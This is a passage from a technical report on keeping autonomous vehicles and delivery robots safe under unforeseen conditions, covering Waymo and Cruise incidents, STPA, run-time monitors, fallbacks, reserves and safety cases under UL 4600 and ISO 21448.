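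The fact that most incidents came after the repair doesn't show that it failed, because the fault had been widespread for only two months before the repair and almost twelve months passed afterwards. If there had been 30 violations in the first period and 40 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. Waymo's answer is incomplete too, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

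Part of the trouble may be that the cars passed school buses for more than one reason. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any case before the August release must have had a different cause from the one in the recall. In a January 2026 case, a remote worker gave the car wrong information, which correcting the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented.

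### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed but drove on, and the water swept it into a creek.

Here the sensors worked, but the response was wrong. SFist suspected that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier versions of its cars stopped completely in traffic at small puddles. That is a guess, but Waymo does have to balance the two errors, because a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road is also dangerous.

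Waymo narrowed its operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and altered maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not change how the software responded to water. Waymo then filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles in May.

The new limits don't seem to have kept every car out of floodwater. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such limits depend on somebody predicting where floods will occur. Waymo was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the recall, and NHTSA asked it to describe the repair in an amended report.

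### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its managers expected new difficulties. Baron reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "the edge cases" (rare and awkward situations) "are different" on freeways. One of Waymo's engineering directors mentioned construction and police activity.

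NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that five months later, on 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone that road authorities had planned, and that five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into active construction lanes. In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

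This time Waymo stopped freeway service until it had found the causes. It updated the software on 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to do more if a car entered a zone anyway.

The repair failed within five months. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how another car tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an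 "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

In these accounts, 16 cars entered construction zones on only four days, in groups of one, five, seven and three. A shared software fault would produce clusters like this, which would seldom occur among independent drivers. Waymo, however, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported.

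Waymo's engineers had named freeway construction and police activity as likely sources of trouble before the service opened, and within a year the cars had failed at both. Designers can foresee a type of event without foreseeing the particular arrangement of cones, signs and traffic that their software can't handle.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote workers give information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. This can be useful after a crash. In January 2026 a child in Santa Monica, California, ran out from between queuing vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

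The same month, a remote worker in Novi gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

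The car had stopped correctly, but a remote worker's answer overrode the stop. The NTSB has not yet explained the worker's mistake. Bainbridge's argument about checking a computer's decisions with too little information may apply, since the worker was more than a thousand miles away and had to judge the scene at short notice. If a robotaxi company counted every remote answer as a rescue, its total would include this mistake.

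During the power cut, remote staff could not answer all the cars' questions. In the construction zones, some cars did not recognise the closure, so they did not request help. Adding remote workers would have helped with the power cut but not with the unrecognised closures.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran its service for a much shorter time. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began its normal manoeuvre of pulling over to clear the road, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision, much as pushing the nose down would have been right if the reading MCAS received had been correct.

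The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, after a dispute over whether Cruise had shown officials the whole video. The California State Assembly still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise had stopped operating by the end of 2024.

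Waymo has had many more reported surprises than Cruise had, partly because it has driven much further. It is still in business partly because none of those surprises has caused an injury like the one in the Cruise crash. Its recall reports also give regulators dates and causes to check against later events, although outsiders can't tell what Waymo leaves out.

Other operators' records from 2026 are harder to compare. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and one day of service is too short to calculate a meaningful crash rate. Academic specialists cited by Infobae, including some at Johns Hopkins University, say the lack of uniform standards makes it hard to compare figures between companies.

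### How the low crash rate and the surprises fit together

An average crash rate can stay low even if a system repeatedly fails in rare conditions. Based on Clubic's figures, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,026. Suppose each of the 16 cars that entered freeway construction zones had a 10% chance of injuring someone. That would add an expected 1.6 injury crashes and change the reduction from 82.0% to 81.8%. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it wouldn't have shown even this change.

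Crash data can also miss such events altogether. Six cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix in April, but because they didn't hit anything, the news report on the city found no crashes there related to freeway construction in the federal data.

The crash comparisons are good evidence on whether automation prevents more human mistakes than it adds failures. On city streets in warm places, automation has so far prevented many more injuries than it has caused. The comparison through June 2026 includes the power cut, the floods and most of the school bus cases, so events of that severity have not cancelled the benefit. It doesn't include an earthquake or count the harm from a blocked ambulance.

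The reported surprises don't give us a failure rate, because nobody has published how many school buses, flooded roads and lane closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. The reports are not a random sample either. The school bus in Austin had cameras that film passing traffic, and a district without them would have caught fewer violations. Passengers post videos of frightening rides much more often than of ordinary ones. Waymo's fleet also grew quickly, and more cars would produce more reports even if each one drove as well as before.

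Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging average safety, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding about freeway construction zones, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and the IIHS data end almost a year before public freeway rides began. California's order reflected this difference by banning the driverless cars from freeways and letting them continue on city streets, where millions of miles of data exist.

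## How can designers prepare for conditions they have not listed?

Waymo's engineers expected trouble in freeway construction zones, and their cars still drove into them. The delivery robot's makers did not expect new kerbs. Designers know both kinds of problem will happen again, and they have a limited budget to prepare. Systems engineers advise them to compare designs across many possible futures and pay for the ability to change later. Woods and Hollnagel would rather strengthen the capacity of people and organisations to adapt. Leveson, their co-editor on the founding book of resilience engineering, wants designers to work out which states of the system are dangerous and then prevent them.

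### Comparing designs across possible futures

In *System Resilience*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues define resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". If an engineer can use only one measure, they suggest the expected availability of that capability. This is the same weighted sum used for the delivery robot's reliability, with scenarios in place of weather.

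For example, one robot fleet depends on the mobile network. It completes 99.5% of its deliveries on ordinary days and none when the network fails. A second fleet plans its routes on board, which makes the robots heavier, and it completes 99% on ordinary days and 80% without the network. If the network is down 1% of the time, the second fleet is better, with 98.8% against 98.5%. If it is down 0.5% of the time, the first is slightly better. The ranking changes at about 0.6%, so the makers most need to find out how much of the time the network is down. But the calculation covers only network failure and leaves out other conditions, such as kerbs.

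Making a design easier to change can help with conditions that nobody listed. Suppose a bolt-on wheel mount adds €300 to the price of a robot and lets the company fit larger wheels later for €400. Without the mount, larger wheels require a new chassis at €2,000. The mount saves €1,600 if the company needs larger wheels, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing them is above about 19%. New kerbs, snow and gravel paths all add to this chance, and the designers don't have to predict which will come first. They do have to guess that the wheels will need changing, and the mount would not help if the city banned robots from its pavements.

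Brtis and colleagues list dozens of other techniques, with definitions and examples but no measurements of how much each one helps. They also cite research finding that systems often lack the resilience principles that experts recommend.

### Safety-II and Leveson's objections

Hollnagel describes two approaches to safety. Safety-I tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, mostly by reacting to failures, while Safety-II tries to make as many things as possible go right and treats people as a source of flexibility. Provan, Woods and colleagues describe the same contrast in *Safety II professionals* as one between centralised control and guided adaptability. A robot company that followed Safety-II would study how its operators manage their everyday work, and give them the time and authority to improvise when things go wrong.

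The argument for this approach is that every design is incomplete, so somebody has to fill the gaps by adapting. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), resilience engineers believe that these adaptations usually contribute to safety and sometimes to incidents, but that investigators often notice only the incidents.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, a paper about healthcare, adds that prevention has always been safety engineers' main aim. Hospitals, for instance, start controlling infection before an outbreak occurs. She also finds "things that go right" too vague to use, because a chemical plant can get one thing right, meeting its daily quota, while polluting the surrounding area.

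Her third objection is that people learn little from success about where the limits are, which is also why drift continues. She thinks an investigator already knows why drivers normally brake in time and needs to find out why one driver did not.

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Hollnagel does not blame Safety-I practices for holding back progress, so his position is milder than the labels imply. Leveson's braking example works only where the designers know why things normally go right. The delivery robot's makers do not know this, because their logs leave out the shopkeeper who lifts robots over the kerb. Studying ordinary trips would reveal him, but it would not show them that a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, so they need Leveson's kind of analysis too.

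The two sides are also closer on the role of people than they first appear. Surfing Complexity describes Leveson as believing that dependence on human adaptation is dangerous because it means the engineers have not controlled the hazards. In her healthcare paper, however, she writes that engineers keep people in systems because people can handle events that designers could not define in advance. She adds that the design has to make this possible. Operators need to be able to see a dangerous state early enough to act. The cockpits of the two crashed 737 MAX aircraft did not meet this requirement.

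Leveson and resilience engineers still disagree about who should anticipate new conditions. Leveson assigns this work to safety specialists and says that nurses and other frontline staff cannot be responsible for it. A resilience engineer could answer that the specialists will probably not be there when the kerbs change.

### STPA applied to a road crossing

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), derives constraints in four steps. Leveson's slide set *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* defines constraints as limits on how a system may achieve its goals.

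1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses. For the delivery robot, one loss is an injury and one hazard is a robot standing in the path of traffic.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. It includes the route planner, the wheels, the remote operators and the company's managers.
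3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, present when harmful, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command, such as a wrong map or a tired operator.

| Unsafe command at a crossing | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| Missing: nobody tells a robot stuck in the road to turn back | A robot that cannot leave the road must retreat at once |
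| Harmful: the planner sends the robot out in front of a van | The robot must not enter the road until the crossing is clear |
| Badly timed: the robot sets off as the lights change | The robot must have enough green time left to finish |
| Too short: the robot halts halfway across | The robot must not start unless it can get off the road on the far side |

The last constraint covers the new kerbs, although nobody listed them. It concerns a dangerous state, being trapped in the road, and applies whether the cause is a new kerb, a parked van or a worn wheel. Working backwards from hazards is useful mainly because a system usually has far fewer dangerous states than possible causes of them.

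The makers still have to enforce the constraint. If the robot judges the far kerb's height from an outdated map, it will set off anyway. A robot that enforces the constraint perfectly will wait on the pavement, because the constraint prevents an injury but doesn't help the robot complete the delivery. STPA also can't protect against a loss that the analysts forgot to name.

Leveson points to the large fall in aviation accident rates as evidence for a system-wide approach. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators changed many things over the same decades, so the fall does not show how much any one method contributed.

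### A monitor built for dry roads

Whichever school they prefer, designers build some safeguards into the machine. According to *Resilience-By-Design* (Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu, 2025), German regulators require a company seeking approval for an autonomous vehicle to show that it can safely control environmental conditions that may occur in service but that tests cannot represent. Mpidi Bita and colleagues also note that the car industry has standards for safety and cybersecurity but none specifically for resilience.

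Run-time assurance uses a monitor to override a complex controller's unsafe actions. The controller may be a neural network that nobody can check completely, but the monitor and its backup, such as full braking, are simple enough to check. In each cycle, the controller proposes an action, and the monitor uses a simple physical model to predict whether that action would keep the vehicle in a defined safe region. If it would not, the monitor substitutes the nearest safe action or switches to the backup.

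For a car, the safe region might include every state in which it can still stop before the obstacle ahead. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the usual stopping distance. Without its extra safety margin, the formula is

d = vτ + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) with a delay of half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 6 m/s², it needs another 33 metres, or 43 in all. In rain, with 3 m/s², it needs 77.

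A monitor whose designers assumed the car could brake at 6 m/s² will allow a 50-metre gap to a stationary lorry in the rain. It will intervene when the gap falls to 43 metres, and the car will hit the lorry at about 14 metres a second. Every part of the monitor will have worked as designed, but the proof that the car always stops in time holds only for roads where it can brake at 6 m/s². The monitor therefore has its own operational design domain, and this wet road is outside it.

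The designers could assume 3 m/s² at all times, but with a 50-metre gap on a dry road, the monitor would slow the car to about 16 metres a second for no benefit. This setting would also not cover ice, where the stopping distance at 1 m/s² is 210 metres.

Designers could also have the car estimate its grip on the road. A cautious rule for uncertain measurements is to allow an action only if it is safe for every state consistent with those measurements. If the car can tell only that braking would slow it at between 3 and 6 m/s², it must plan for 3. This is safer, but the monitor now depends on the grip estimate, which could be wrong if it relies on a sensor that detects rain on the windscreen but not spilled diesel on the road.

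A control barrier function brings in the limit gradually instead of waiting for the last moment. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

For a delivery robot beside a road, h can be its distance from the edge of the pavement. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the edge at up to 2 metres a second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres a second from 0.5 metres away. It never crosses the edge, provided it locates the edge correctly. If its map puts the edge 0.5 metres too far out, the robot can reach the real edge at 0.5 metres a second and drive into the road.

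A monitor that reads the same data as the controller will share its errors. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. If the monitor detects that a pallet blocks its view beyond 0.8 metres, it rejects the move. But if the monitor and the planner both use an old map that shows an empty aisle, both will allow the move. MCAS was also a protective function, and it overrode two crews, each time because of a false reading from one sensor.

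Or reviews eleven streams of research and finds that none provides a complete check between a learned model and a physical action. The mathematical proofs behind monitors are strong evidence of how the monitors behave under the conditions the proofs assume, but not of how often those conditions fail to hold in service.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor would be more useful if the machine could detect when it has left familiar conditions. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual approach, in which a second classifier checks whether each input resembles the training data and the system can reject those that don't. One early method, ODIN, relied on the main network's confidence. The paper also cites work showing that an attacker can alter unfamiliar inputs so that the detector accepts them, and suggests checking every layer of the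 network instead of only the final output.

Methods have changed since 2019, but even an accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

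A false-alarm rate of about 1% would overwhelm the robot company's help desk. If each of the 20,000 robots checks one scene a minute, the fleet checks 1.2 million an hour and produces about 12,000 false alarms. The desk can answer 750 requests an hour and already receives 500, so the rate would have to fall to about one in 4,800 for operators to answer every alarm. A detector with a threshold that strict would miss more real surprises. Slowing down briefly on each alarm would be much less of a burden than calling an operator.

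Detectors also miss conditions that look ordinary. The repainted kerbs, for example, would look normal in any comparison with the training images. In a crash that Mpidi Bita and colleagues discuss, a Tesla's radar did not detect a trailer crossing its path, and its camera did not identify the trailer's white side as an obstacle. The car could not detect that it had reached the limits of its functions.

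Comparing results with predictions can reveal some of these cases. If a robot predicts that its front wheels will rise three centimetres on a ramp and they do not rise at all, something about the ramp is wrong, however familiar it looked. This check works only after the robot has acted, so it suits a slow robot at a kerb much better than a car approaching a trailer.

### Stopping as a fallback

Once a machine detects a problem, it needs a safe response. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip usually enters a minimal risk condition, which is often a stop. Brtis and colleagues distinguish between two such states. In a safe state, the system avoids an unacceptable loss. In a neutral state, people can also safely do nothing while they decide what to do next. A robot waiting at the side of a wide pavement is in a neutral state, but one that has stopped on a tram line isn't, because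 somebody has to move it soon.

Stopping has failed as a safety measure on real roads when designers' assumptions about it were false. During the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, although a single stopped car might have been harmless. A Cruise car pulled over after a collision, which is usually safe, but a pedestrian was underneath it. Waymo's designers needed to consider how many cars might stop at once, and Cruise's needed to consider what might be under the car.

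*Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024), a report on a research seminar, points out that an autonomous system must sometimes keep operating to stay safe. A delivery drone over a crowd, for example, cannot safely shut down. A car may also need to keep driving for a while. If its main computer fails 400 metres before the next safe place to pull over, and it continues at 10 metres a second, the backup has to sense the road, steer and brake for 40 seconds. A backup that can only brake will leave the car stopped in a lane of moving traffic.

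The best fallback depends on where the machine is when the problem occurs. Designers can give the machine an ordered list of fallbacks, such as pulling into a side street, then moving to the edge of the road, then stopping in the lane with its lights flashing. They also have to test each fallback with the equipment that would still be working.

### Systems that adjust themselves

A machine that changes its own behaviour may not need to stop. Many designs for this use the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, which Burton and colleagues discuss. At the new kerbs, a robot fleet would monitor its attempts to cross and detect that failures had jumped from one in 200 attempts to nearly every attempt. It would analyse the data and find that the failures occurred at rebuilt crossings. It would plan routes that avoided those crossings and execute the plan by sending the new routes to every robot. All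 four steps use shared knowledge, such as the map and a model of what the wheels can climb.

The loop can only find explanations and responses that its knowledge allows. If the map records crossings but not the dates of roadworks, the analysis cannot link the failures to the rebuilding. If every permitted route uses a rebuilt crossing, the planner cannot find an alternative.

The loop can also overreact. Suppose 100 robots need to cross a road every ten minutes, and each of two crossings can handle 60 in that time. If all 100 use the first crossing, 40 must queue. Each robot runs the same software, sees the same queue and switches to the second crossing, where 40 robots queue ten minutes later. Then they all switch back. Letting each robot switch with a probability of one half would send about 50 to each crossing and end the queues. Participants in Burton's seminar proposed using measures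 from control theory to detect such problems, including how long a system takes to settle after a disturbance and how far it overshoots.

They also discussed antifragile systems, which use each disturbance to handle the next one better. After the first city rebuilds its kerbs, for example, the fleet might learn to check kerb heights after any roadworks. This learning weakens the test evidence, as a software update does. The makers can limit the problem by allowing the loop to choose only among behaviours they have tested, such as different routes at the same speed, but the fleet then adapts less.

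The seminar's participants concluded that researchers still need to agree on definitions, measures and engineering methods, so this work is at an earlier stage than run-time assurance.

### Backups that differ from each other

Identical backups share their design errors, as Ariane 5's two reference units did. Brtis and colleagues recommend diversification, which means performing the same function with different technologies, data, suppliers or communication paths.

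Different designs can still fail together, because some situations are hard for all of them. If two obstacle detectors each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because of low sun on wet ground, each detector might fail in 9% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. Each would still fail about once in 1,000 uses overall, but both would fail together in 0.81% of the hard situations (9% × 9%). That is about once in 12,000 uses overall, or about 80 times the one-in-a-million rate.

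The same effect has appeared in software experiments. In an experiment John Knight and Leveson reported in 1986, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Across a million tests, more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Diversity works better when the designs have different weaknesses. Low sun interferes with a camera but not with a bumper switch, which detects an obstacle only on contact. Makers can also vary the software across a fleet, so that a flaw in one version stops only some of the robots. At Burton's seminar, Kerstin Eder described a related idea for cybersecurity, in which makers build more "Engineered Significant Differences" into vehicles. However, each version of the software needs its own test evidence, so a maker who needs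 3,000 failure-free trips to support a claim about one version needs 6,000 to support it for two.

### Keeping capacity in reserve

Reserve capacity lets a system's existing parts do more than usual, whatever causes the extra demand, whereas a backup replaces a part that fails. Engineers can sometimes create a reserve in an emergency by accepting worse performance.

*Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) applies this to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid. It defines one measure for the capacity an inverter has left for future contingencies and another for the temporary loss of performance that the controller accepts. Suppose a damaged inverter can supply 80 units and the grid is taking 75. The reserve is five units, so another small fault would push the inverter to its limit. If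 the controller reduces the output to 65 with a supervisor's approval, the grid loses ten units now but the reserve grows to 15.

In simulations with several successive faults, the method kept the inverter away from its limits and regulated the voltage better than conventional adaptive or fault-tolerant control. All the faults were losses of actuator effectiveness, so the results do not show how the method would handle other kinds of problems, such as false measurements.

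### Returning control smoothly after an anomaly

Reserves also matter when a machine hands control to a person. Many autopilots disengage when they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for the pilot to take over. Farjadian, Annaswamy and Woods proposed an alternative based on capacity for manoeuvre. For an aircraft, they measured this capacity as the gap between the current command to an actuator, such as the motor that moves a control surface, and the actuator's physical limit. The pilot should step in when this reserve starts to shrink, before it runs out.

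Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two versions of this idea with people. In the first, 15 participants, mostly students, used a desktop simulator in which an autopilot kept the aircraft's nose on a moving target. The aircraft's behaviour then changed suddenly, and participants had to take over with a joystick when they heard a sound. The sound came immediately, after 5.5 seconds, or after 1.1 seconds, when a formula based on the remaining capacity triggered it.

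| When the sound came | Rise in tracking error around the anomaly | Tracking error over the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 82 | 354 |
| After 1.1 seconds (based on capacity) | 26 | 348 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 216 | 383 |
| Never (autopilot only) | Not given | 478 |

The late handover was clearly the worst of the three. The capacity-based handover was the smoothest, although its error over the whole flight did not differ significantly from that of the immediate handover. With a milder anomaly and only three participants, the timing of the handover made no clear difference.

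The experimental conditions favoured the method in two ways. Participants were waiting for a signal with a joystick in front of them, and reacted in about a second. Eraslan and colleagues had also simulated the same harsh and mild anomalies and used the results to set the formula's parameters separately for each. Designers would have no such parameters for an anomaly that nobody had simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal would come at the right time for one.

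The autopilot on its own had the largest remaining capacity because it did not use its actuators effectively. A large reserve is therefore a poor sign if the machine is failing at its task.

In the second version, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts how cautiously it uses its actuators. The pilot chooses a number μ from 1 to 20. When the autopilot's command u passes the start of a buffer zone, b, the system replaces it with

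(u + μb)/(1 + μ).

If the actuator's limit is 1 and the buffer starts at 0.75, setting μ to 1 reduces a command of 1.2 to 0.975, which leaves almost no reserve. Setting μ to 5 reduces it to 0.825. The higher setting keeps more capacity for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely.

Ten of the earlier participants tried this with a simulated F-16 fighter whose actuators lost most of their effectiveness in two stages. Eraslan and colleagues report smaller errors and more remaining capacity when people supervised this way. They also report that the best settings for single anomalies stopped working when two anomalies combined, so a pilot who had memorised those settings would have had to find new ones during the emergency.

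### What reserves and safeguards cost

Managers tend to cut reserves because reserves look like waste on ordinary days. In *From Chance to Choice*, a thesis on machines that combine software and physical parts, Caldas (2024) criticises computer science for also favouring short-term efficiency. A company can at least work out how often it would have to use a reserve to justify the cost.

At the help desk, 25 reserve operators reduced the loss in a two-hour surge by about 115,000 robot-hours. If a robot-hour is worth €2, the reserve saves €230,000 per surge. If keeping the operators on call costs €100,000 a year, they pay for themselves when such surges occur more than once every 2.3 years. Suppose the company can think of ten possible causes, each likely to produce a surge once in 20 years. No single cause would justify the cost, but together they produce a surge every two years, which is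 often enough to justify it. Any causes the company has not thought of make the case stronger. A general reserve can therefore be a better purchase than ten specific safeguards, provided managers do not use it up on ordinary work.

Each added safeguard can also act when it shouldn't. If seven safeguards each stop the delivery robot needlessly on one trip in 1,000, about 0.7% of trips will end that way. The robot originally failed on 1.35% of trips, so the safeguards would have to prevent more than half of those failures just to keep the overall failure rate the same. They may still be worthwhile if they prevent injuries and the needless stops only delay groceries.

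Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Seven safeguards form 21 pairs, and the makers need to consider what happens when both safeguards in a pair act at once. If the input detector halts robots at a crossing because the light is unusual, the self-adjusting route planner may record the crossing as blocked and send the whole fleet elsewhere. In Waymo's school bus problem, a new prediction method similarly triggered an existing feature for giving way to buses.

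Removing a hazard avoids much of this. Leveson ranks eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and reducing its effects third. In her hospital example, feeding tubes and oxygen lines have connectors of different shapes, so staff cannot connect one to the other. This design needs no software or alarm, although universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient.

A low top speed does something similar for the delivery robot. At 1.5 metres a second with a half-second delay, it stops in 1.1 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s² and in 1.5 metres if it brakes at half that rate. A wrong assumption about grip adds less than 40 centimetres, compared with 33 metres for the car. The makers can then use a simpler monitor and need not foresee every substance that might make a pavement slippery. A slow robot would still have stopped at the new kerbs, so the company would also need a second route or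 some spare operators to keep its deliveries going.

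## How can safety be maintained after deployment?

The delivery robot's low top speed protects people only as long as nobody raises it. In the third year, the sales department may ask to raise it from 1.5 to 2.5 metres a second. At the higher speed, a surface with half the expected grip would add about a metre to the stopping distance, compared with less than 40 centimetres at 1.5 metres a second. Someone at the company has to remember that the makers chose a simple monitor because the robot was slow.

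### Claims that can expire

Companies write safety cases partly to preserve this kind of knowledge. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test record or a calculation. A case that doesn't address later changes describes the system only as it was at release. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the case for an autonomous system also address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change.

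*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists weak evidence, an incomplete breakdown of a claim and a violated design assumption as possible defects in a safety case. A careful reviewer could find the first two before release. But a design assumption can become false years later, and rereading the safety case would not reveal it.

Some assumptions are uncertain from the start because the best evidence comes from years of service, which a new system hasn't had. For example, a developer may have to take a motor's failure rate from a handbook. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose attaching a "safety contract" to such an assumption. The contract specifies what to measure in service and which part of the safety argument to revisit if the measurements differ from the assumed value.

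### One claim about standing water

The table follows one claim at a hypothetical company, with invented numbers. The claim is that a robotaxi stops before standing water too deep to cross, which one of Waymo's cars failed to do in April 2026.

| Step | Entry for the water claim |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 600 test runs with no entry into the water; the car stopped 12 metres short on average |
| Assumptions | The sensors can tell deep water from wet asphalt, and the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² or more in rain |
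| Field indicators | The distance left at each stop, and any entry into deep water |
| Trigger | One entry, or three stops in the last 50 with less than 5 metres left |
| Restriction | No trips on flood-prone roads when forecasters expect heavy rain |
| Repair | New software, tested on the old runs and on a reconstruction of the event |
| Renewed approval | The company submits the revised case to whoever accepted the original |

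The 600 runs support an upper limit of one entry in 200 encounters under the test conditions, based on the 3/n rule. The field indicators show whether real roads resemble those conditions.

The company should decide before release what will trigger a restriction, because managers who want to keep the service running after an incident can usually find a reason to treat the incident as a special case. The restriction should take effect before engineers know the cause, since finding it can take weeks. Lifting the restriction requires evidence about the repaired software, because the original 600 runs used a different version.

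The repair could also make the car stop for every puddle. The safety case therefore needs another claim, that the car doesn't stop for shallow water in fast traffic, with its own indicator. Otherwise the engineers might miss the new problem, because the indicators for deep water would show only an improvement.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies that follow it to link field data to the safety case. Its core chapters list what a safety case should address, grade the detailed points from "mandatory" to "recommended", and include "pitfalls" to avoid. The standard's field measures are called safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case.

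An ordinary performance figure, such as the average number of hard stops per 1,000 miles, is not tied to a specific claim, so if it rises, engineers may not know which claim to re-examine. An SPI can also reveal a false claim when nobody has been hurt. If the brakes slow the cars at only 2.5 m/s² in rain, an assumption behind the water claim is false, even if every car has stopped in time so far.

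Some of the most useful safety performance indicators (SPIs) show whether the field data look as expected. If the city closes 30 streets for flooding in one month and the cars report no deep water, they may have avoided those streets or driven through the water without detecting it. The company can find out which by comparing the cars' routes with the list of closures.

UL 4600 largely leaves companies to choose their own thresholds. A company could set them so loosely that no indicator ever crossed one, so an assessor needs to check the thresholds as well as the list of indicators.

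### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A safety performance indicator (SPI) can cover only a claim that somebody has written down. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 also deals with hazards that nobody has identified. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, and the examples of "unknown" scenarios are ones that a company would recognise only later.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Light rain on a familiar road | A carnival procession that the car would handle well |
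| Hazardous | Deep water at night | Water that reflects the sky and looks like dry road |

Developers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by using varied tests and long drives to find new scenarios, which they can then handle as known ones. The search continues after release because the standard also calls for monitoring in the field.

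Discovering a hazard doesn't by itself make the cars safer. When a car first drives into water that looks like dry road, the scenario moves from unknown to known, but the other cars remain just as likely to do the same until the company restricts or repairs them. A known, safe scenario can also become hazardous, as crossing a kerb did for the delivery robot when the city rebuilt the kerbs. The company therefore needs to review the four areas regularly, even if it has stopped changing its software.

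### Introducing new software gradually

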